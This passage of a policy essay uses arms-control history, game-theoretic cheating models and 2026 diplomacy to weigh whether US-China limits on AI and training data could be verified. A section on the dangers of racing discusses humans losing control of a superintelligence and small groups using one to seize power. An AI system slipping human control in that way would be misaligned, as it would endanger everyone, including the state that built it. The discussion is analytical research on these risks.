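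Other scholars look for causes besides inspection. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states also negotiate to gain an advantage over rivals, as the Nixon administration did in 1972. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be willing to bargain. Vaynman has since stressed domestic politics. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises her argument that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible, which would fit Argentina and Brazil. The trade-off is probably best understood as a reason states that want a deal often can't get one.

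### Counting missiles until 2026

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows what rivals can achieve by exchanging military data and how such an exchange can end. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to *FACTBOX* (2026), by the Russian state news agency TASS, the United States met the limits in September 2017 and Russia in February 2018.

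Each side kept its weapons but told the other a lot about them. Twice a year they exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. They gave each missile an identifying number and reported when it moved. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors could arrive at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. These arrangements also eased Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and they worked for almost a decade.

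Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors. It said that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States, which gave the Americans a one-sided advantage. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases two months earlier, and Putin claimed that NATO specialists had helped equip them. He had political reasons to pressure Washington, but the fear was also plausible, because an inspector at a bomber base sees things that would help someone attack it.

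Russia also stopped sending data, but both sides said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Satellites could still show roughly what each side had. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 for reasons that had little to do with inspection. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Experts expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that China says it will not negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller.

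The two governments agreed that week to resume talks between their armed forces. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Washington had not accepted Moscow's offer to keep the limits and that the two sides were not discussing a replacement.

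Years of detailed disclosure did not produce enough trust to survive a war, which is worrying for AI. Inspections and data exchanges ended years before the limits on weapons did, so each side knew less about the other just as the war made them more hostile. An AI agreement between the United States and China could break down in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, or lapse because a third country was catching up.

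### Does a lasting agreement need disclosure?

Past cases only partly support the claim that most durable arms control agreements required states to disclose information. If most did, strict data sovereignty would stand in the way of a similar agreement on AI.

| Agreement | What members had to show | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | Firms' accounts and investment plans | 1952–2002 |
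| Argentine–Brazilian agency | Nuclear plants and stocks | Since 1991 |
| INF Treaty | Missile sites and a factory | 1988–2019 |
| New START | Missile and bomber data, and the weapons themselves | 2011–2026 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nothing, but they could not hide from satellites | 1972–2002 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Basic particulars of new ships | 1922–1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing binding | Since 1975, but with a huge Soviet violation |

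The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the clearest exception. It limited defences against nuclear missiles and lasted 30 years without inspectors, because each side could check the other with satellites and other means of its own. Radars and missile launchers are large and stay in one place, so neither side had to tell the other much. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences, not because it could not see what Russia was doing.

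Disclosure doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe among the agreements that states had abandoned before New START broke down. All three involved a great deal of openness. Open Skies members even let each other fly over their territory and take photographs.

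The history of arms control suggests that rivals need to be able to see whatever they have agreed to limit. They can do this on their own when the object is big and takes years to build, but they need the other side to let them in when it is small, mobile or hard to tell from a civilian product. Even the agreements that relied on satellites restricted secrecy. SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let states keep their files private, but prohibited them from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately concealing what the satellites were meant to observe, such as missile silos.

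Data sovereignty need not prevent this kind of openness. A government that controls its own data can choose to disclose some of it, as the United States and Russia did with their missile figures for more than a decade. The obstacles are laws that make secrecy the default and officials who see every foreign request as a threat. Under China's Data Security Law or the American bulk-data rule, exchanging such data with the other country would require at least an exception.

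### How data differ from steel, ships and uranium

Arms-control history is a better guide to limits on chips than to limits on data, because data is harder to count. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and this is truer of data than of most other parts of AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre's walls, power line and cooling equipment, but they can't show what data a developer has. A dataset has no fixed shape or location, and a drive that would fit in a suitcase can hold millions of medical scans.

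Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, which are not large objects and are hard to tell from civilian equivalents. Data have the same problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technologies are hardest to control when they are integrated into both the economy and the armed forces and inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses. Satellite photographs of farmland can train a model to estimate harvests or to find camouflaged tanks. To learn which, an inspector would have to see what the developers did with the photographs, and probably much else in the same building. The High Authority had a mild version of this problem because it could not read a firm's steel accounts without reading its other accounts.

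Data also spread differently because they are non-rival. An international authority could in principle have owned every uranium mine and kept the ore from everyone else, but it could never be sure of owning every copy of a dataset. A data pool can give its members data they lacked, but it can't take away what they already have. For the same reason, states can't disarm by deleting data as they did by destroying missiles. American and Soviet inspectors watched crews crush, burn or blow up the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. Inspectors who watched a government wipe a hard drive wouldn't learn whether it had kept copies elsewhere.

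A breach can also happen much faster. A navy that broke the Washington treaty needed years to build a battleship, which gave its rivals time to start building too, but someone can copy a dataset in hours. Training a model on the data still takes time and chips, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that. But in Coe and Vaynman's terms, a breach involving the data alone is likely to succeed quickly and unlikely to be detected, the combination that leaves the least room for a deal.

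Inspecting data is also riskier than inspecting steel companies or warheads. Inspectors could read a steel company's accounts without taking any steel, and count covered warheads without learning how to make them. But inspectors who read a dataset may be able to copy it, as foreign officers could if a navy let them examine its sonar archive. Unless inspectors can check a dataset without reading it, the trade-off between transparency and security is about as severe as it can be.

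## Why might agreements on data and AI fail under competitive pressure?

Even with good inspections, an agreement can fail when one member thinks it could win by breaking the agreement. That member's government will weigh what it could gain from dominance against the chance that other members catch it, and will consider whether the others are already cheating.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two states have agreed to limit their most advanced AI and share its benefits equally. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate how the decision works. Dominance is worth 100 to either state, an equal share is worth 50, and losing is worth 0. One of them considers breaking the agreement in secret. With probability q, the other catches it, and it then forfeits its share and pays a penalty of 50. If it escapes detection, it achieves dominance with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. On average,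 cheating is worth

100p(1 − q) − 50q

If p is 0.8 and the chance of detection, q, is 0.2, cheating yields 54, which is more than the 50 from keeping the deal. If q is 0.5, cheating yields only 15. With p at 0.8, keeping the deal yields more once q rises above about 0.23.

Withholding data would change this calculation very little, because a developer with plenty of chips can make up for most missing text. Suppose other states' data laws cut a cheating state's chance of winning from 80% to 78%. With a 20% chance of detection, cheating would still yield 52.4. To make the deal hold, other states would have to cut the chance of winning to below 75%, or instead raise the chance of detection by just over three percentage points.

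The size of the penalty matters too. If other states only complain when they catch a cheat, as the United States did for years over the INF Treaty, the penalty might be 10 instead of 50. They would then need a 33% chance of detection to make cheating unprofitable.

### Fear that the other side is cheating

A state may also break a deal that it would rather keep, because it expects its rival to break it first. Let r be the probability that the rival cheats. A state that keeps its word then gets nothing, so keeping the deal is worth 50(1 − r) on average. If the chance of detection is 50%, the deal fails once r exceeds 0.7. With weaker detection, it takes much less fear to break it:

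| Chance of detection (q) | Value of cheating | Deal fails once r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | Fails even without fear |
| 25% | 47.5 | 5% |
| 30% | 41 | 18% |
| 40% | 28 | 44% |
| 50% | 15 | 70% |

Detection that is only just good enough therefore leaves a deal that one alarming intelligence report could destroy.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In the paper's example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race.

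The alternative to a trust dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In the invented example, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because states can tolerate more doubt about each other when a race would be much worse than mutual restraint. This follows from the payoffs they assume, but it only helps if leaders believe a race would be that bad.

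The invented example treats cheating as a single decision, but states would have more to lose if the agreement benefited them every year. It also leaves out the chance that a rival who cheats might fail or get caught, and that a state is less likely to win if its rival is cheating too. Including these factors would make the deal more stable than it appears in the table. But losing might be worse than getting nothing. If losing had a payoff of −40, a 50% chance of detection would sustain the deal only until r reached about 43%, instead of 70%.

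There are also more than two parties that could cheat. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Few could have competed with the leading American and Chinese companies, but a deal between the United States and China could still fail if a third country began to catch up.

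### Checking computers

Inspectors would have a much better chance of detecting a large AI training run than the data it uses. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 3.6 × 10^25 calculations. A cluster of 20,000 modern AI chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would finish in about 52 days. The chips would draw nearly 30 megawatts, more electricity than 20,000 American homes use, while the text would fit on a few large hard drives.

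*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states could use satellites and other means of their own to watch such large data centres being built, without learning anything new about each other's secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says today's leading projects are visible because they need many thousands of chips, but it warns that this could change.

A cheat could divide its 20,000 chips among ten sites, each drawing less than 3 megawatts. These sites would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary data centres. Better methods could also reduce the number of chips it needs. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, 625 chips could do the same job after five years. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that started with good detection would probably get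 weaker unless its members kept tightening the limits.

Inspectors can't learn enough about what the chips are doing from occasional visits, even if they know where every large data centre is. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors could make two or three visits during a 52-day training run. If a country had 50 suitable data centres and inspectors picked one at random each time, they would have a 4 to 6% chance of visiting the right one before training ended. The invented deal needs a chance of at least 23%, so inspectors would have to monitor sites continuously or use other sources of information.

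Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. Such controls might record how much work a chip has done, or stop it from joining a large training run without permission. Several weak methods can add up to a fairly strong one. If four methods each had an independent 15% chance of exposing a cheat, there would be a 48% chance that at least one of them would.

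Methods of verifying compliance would often fail together, because a government that hid a data centre from satellites would also choose its staff carefully and keep auditors away. Whistleblowers may be less likely to come forward in China, where the state controls the press, than in the United States. The two countries would then have different chances of catching the other cheating, and the one that knew less might leave the agreement even if its rival was complying.

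Much about how to monitor and verify limits on AI is still unsolved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists about 400 research questions, including how governments could monitor the computing power they already know about. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether states could verify such limits and would accept the monitoring required.

### Checking data

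Inspectors can check some things about training data too, if the developer cooperates. One possible method has three steps:

1. Before training, the developer makes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The inspectors keep the list of fingerprints.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model.
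3. The inspectors choose two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them, on the developer's own computers, using the files on the list. If the developer really used those files, the result should match the second copy.

If inspectors repeated part of the training on site, the files would never have to leave the building, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Repeating 2% of the training would also need only about 2% of the original computing power. But chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors would have to accept an approximate match, which might leave room for a small amount of undeclared data. They would also need a person or a program to look inside the files to check for, say, another country's medical records.

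More seriously, the method covers only the training a developer declares. A developer could pass the inspection, copy the finished model to another site and train it further on banned records. The extra training might take a few hundred chips a few days.

A data owner can try to catch such a cheat by planting false records, as mapmakers have drawn fake streets to catch people who copy their maps. A hospital could add a patient with an invented name and a very unusual set of illnesses. If a foreign model later described that patient, the hospital would know that someone had trained it on a stolen copy. But the hospital has to be able to query the model, and an army is unlikely to let foreigners query its models.

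None of these methods can count copies of a dataset, so an agreement on data alone would be very easy to break. For general-purpose AI, this may not matter much, because a state would gain little by breaking the agreement. In the invented example, secretly using the withheld data would raise a state's chance of winning by only two percentage points. An agreement to limit the most advanced models should therefore rely mainly on checking chips, with any checks on data as a supplement.

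Small military models are the exception, because they depend more on data and less on chips. Suppose an army wanted to train a model with 300 million parameters to recognise vehicles, using drone footage cut into 100 billion small pieces. A single chip could do this in about five days. Neither satellites nor electricity bills would reveal the training, and the footage could be stored on a drive in a desk. A treaty banning such training would depend almost entirely on trust or informants.

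Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control is unlikely to work for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. They propose separate agreements for systems such as autonomous drones and want the main treaty to cover only the most advanced general-purpose projects. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This is doubtful, because the companies that train the largest models also sell them to hospitals, banks and software firms. An inspector might easily see that a company was training a huge model but struggle to tell whether it was meant as a commercial product or a bid for dominance.

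### How much is winning worth?

The chance that a state that cheats wins, p, depends on how likely it is to develop the most advanced AI first and how likely that lead is to give it dominance. People who favour a race tend to assume that being first is enough to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

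*The Manhattan Trap* sets out two conditions for superintelligence to give a country a decisive military advantage. First, it would have to greatly increase military power in a very short time. If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or interfere before the leader had won. Second, it would have to break nuclear deterrence, for example by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate. Otherwise, even a far weaker nuclear power could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

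Critics point out that superior technology seldom decides limited wars, in which governments commit only part of their resources. The United States had an economy more than a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's and far better weapons. By a common estimate it spent $2.3 trillion on the war, but it left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. It probably could have won by fighting without restraint, but American voters and leaders did not value the political aims enough to do that. Better AI could have improved American intelligence and tactics without making the war matter more to them.

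The history of limited wars is a good argument against the idea that a country with a large lead in AI could make every other country obey. It is less convincing for a war in which both sides thought their survival was at stake, since neither would hold back. AI might also reduce the burden of fighting so much that a government no longer needed much public support for it. This history suggests that dominance would be less valuable than it might seem, but it won't reassure a government that fears total defeat.

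Other doubts apply even to a total war. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also mention analysts who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI don't last, citing a comparison in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Such comparisons don't measure military strength, and a short lead might still be enough if superintelligence could improve itself very quickly. But the shrinking gap is a reason to doubt that a state could stay ahead for long just by starting first.

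These doubts could help an agreement far more than withholding data would. Suppose a state that cheats has an 80% chance of getting the most advanced AI first, but being first brings dominance only 60% of the time. Its chance of winning falls to 48%, so even if it were never caught, cheating would yield 48, less than the 50 from keeping the deal. The states could then do without inspectors, unless they feared that others would cheat.

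Leaders act on what they believe an AI lead is worth, and they may not find out its real value until someone tries to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists turning a lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult problems that an American national AI project would face. A president who expected the project to solve this problem might still break an agreement in order to pursue that advantage.

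### Why winning may be dangerous for the winner

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that racing would still be self-defeating because the racer would face three dangers.

One danger of a race to build superintelligence is war. China or Russia might attack an American project before it was finished, as *Superintelligence Strategy* warns. They might hope that a limited strike would not lead to a nuclear war. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could also try to keep the project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they would win, but then the race would be so close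 that the United States could not count on winning and might lose if it slowed down for safety.

Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't steal the model have more reason to attack. If spies can steal it, rivals will keep up by using work that the racing state funded.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. A decisive lead would also require very fast progress, leaving developers little time to learn how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger must be larger if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a race believe. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree.

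The third danger is to the winner's own political system. A few people in a company or a security agency might control an AI system more powerful than the rest of the state, and they could use it to seize power. Americans who want to beat China in order to protect democracy could therefore lose their democracy even if they win the race.

All three dangers make dominance worth less. Suppose a state that wins by cheating has a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, as bad for it as dominance is good. Dominance is then worth 80 on average instead of 100. With an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of detection, cheating yields about 41 instead of 54, so it is no longer worthwhile. Even a 4% chance of disaster would be enough to make cheating a worse choice than complying.

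Fear of a rival can lead a state to build superintelligence even when it recognises the danger, as an example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. An agreement would have to convince American leaders that the chance of China building one was below 10%, which would be hard because inspectors might miss a hidden site.

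Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, warning that in a race the United States might lose, provoke a war, or create an AI that nobody controls. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and a nuclear power is unlikely to bomb another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving very rapidly.

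Their most practical suggestion is that states cooperate on methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been terrible for Americans too. A state likewise gains nothing if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. States can share safety methods without inspecting each other or trusting promises, so the temptation to cheat that threatens other agreements hardly arises. But an AI that reliably obeys orders is also more useful to an army, so governments might hold back some of their best methods.

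### How "arms race" became an argument against limits

A government can keep an international agreement only if it can restrain its own companies. Abiri argues that talk of an AI arms race has made this harder. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. If each country removes its rules for fear that the others will, all of them end up less safe.

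He finds this argument in both American parties and in the industry, though many of his examples come from the Trump administration and its allies. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI rules made by US states, but it did not become law. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership. OpenAI similarly warned the government that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and argued in the same submission that rules made by US states could weaken national security.

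Companies with very different problems have also benefited from fear of China. For a Senate hearing in 2018, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg had notes saying that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones. A company can sincerely worry about China and also benefit when politicians do, so its interest doesn't prove the argument false, but it is a good reason to check such claims against other evidence.

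Abiri sees a similar but weaker pattern in China. In April 2025 President Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. When China's regulators completed their rules on generative AI in 2023, they dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies could not realistically meet, but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He acknowledges that the evidence is less direct than in the United States, because Chinese officials debate policy in private. The regulators may have relaxed the rules mainly to help the economy.

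Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see no sign yet of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they cite a scholar who thinks the story of a race comes mostly from American companies and commentators. Xi's statements show that China wants to lead in AI, but a country can compete in chips and software without trying to be first to superintelligence. The United States hasn't consistently acted like a country in an all-out race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

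In the invented example, talk of a race increases r, the suspected chance that the other side is cheating, whether or not there is a race. It also makes winning sound more valuable. If American leaders keep saying they must win, China may decide it has to race too, which would give the Americans evidence for what they feared.

These examples are better evidence of how often officials and companies use the argument than of what it has changed. The failed ban on state rules suggests that it doesn't always succeed. It could still be very effective against a treaty, because opponents would only need to suggest that China was cheating, and inspectors could not easily disprove this if they had only a modest chance of detecting violations.

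### What Washington and Beijing said about slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. All three men lead major American developers, but their public support for restraint does not bind their companies to it.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded two days later that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development of AI. He didn't say whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did.

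President Trump dismissed the warnings at about the same time. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that the United States had to beat China in AI. He called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and suggested that the people spreading them might be helping China.

Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, said in an editorial quoted by Mint that Amodei really wanted to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion had some basis, because American technology leaders had combined calls for a slowdown with calls for tighter curbs on Chinese developers. If a proposal would slow both sides but also cut off one side's supplies, that side sees it as an attempt to win.

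The president's remarks are a serious problem for the argument that racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile. A leader who thinks that loss of control is a hoax won't subtract that risk from the value of winning. In the invented example, dominance would still look worth 100 to him, and detection would have to be much better to keep him in the deal than it would for a leader who took the danger seriously.

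Beijing was less dismissive. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator updated its AI safety framework, which warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier to scale and calls for monitoring whether the technology might advance beyond human control. But the Chinese government still treats AI as a source of economic growth and global power, and executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slower pace.

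The US government also limited what it would discuss. After the two presidents met in late September and set up their dialogue on AI, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed diplomacy but opposed common rules. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At the time of the meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

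Treasury Secretary Bessent took a milder tone on 10 November. He said the two countries had to reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" and should have no illusions about their differences. He wanted them to reduce shared risks while continuing to compete.

None of these officials offered to slow down if the other side did the same and allowed checks. A government would give up little by making such an offer, because it would not have to slow down unless its rival accepted. The offer would also make it harder for the rival to claim that restraint was a trick. But a president who says he has to win would find the offer awkward to make, and a Chinese government that accepted it would have to let foreigners check what its largest data centres were doing.
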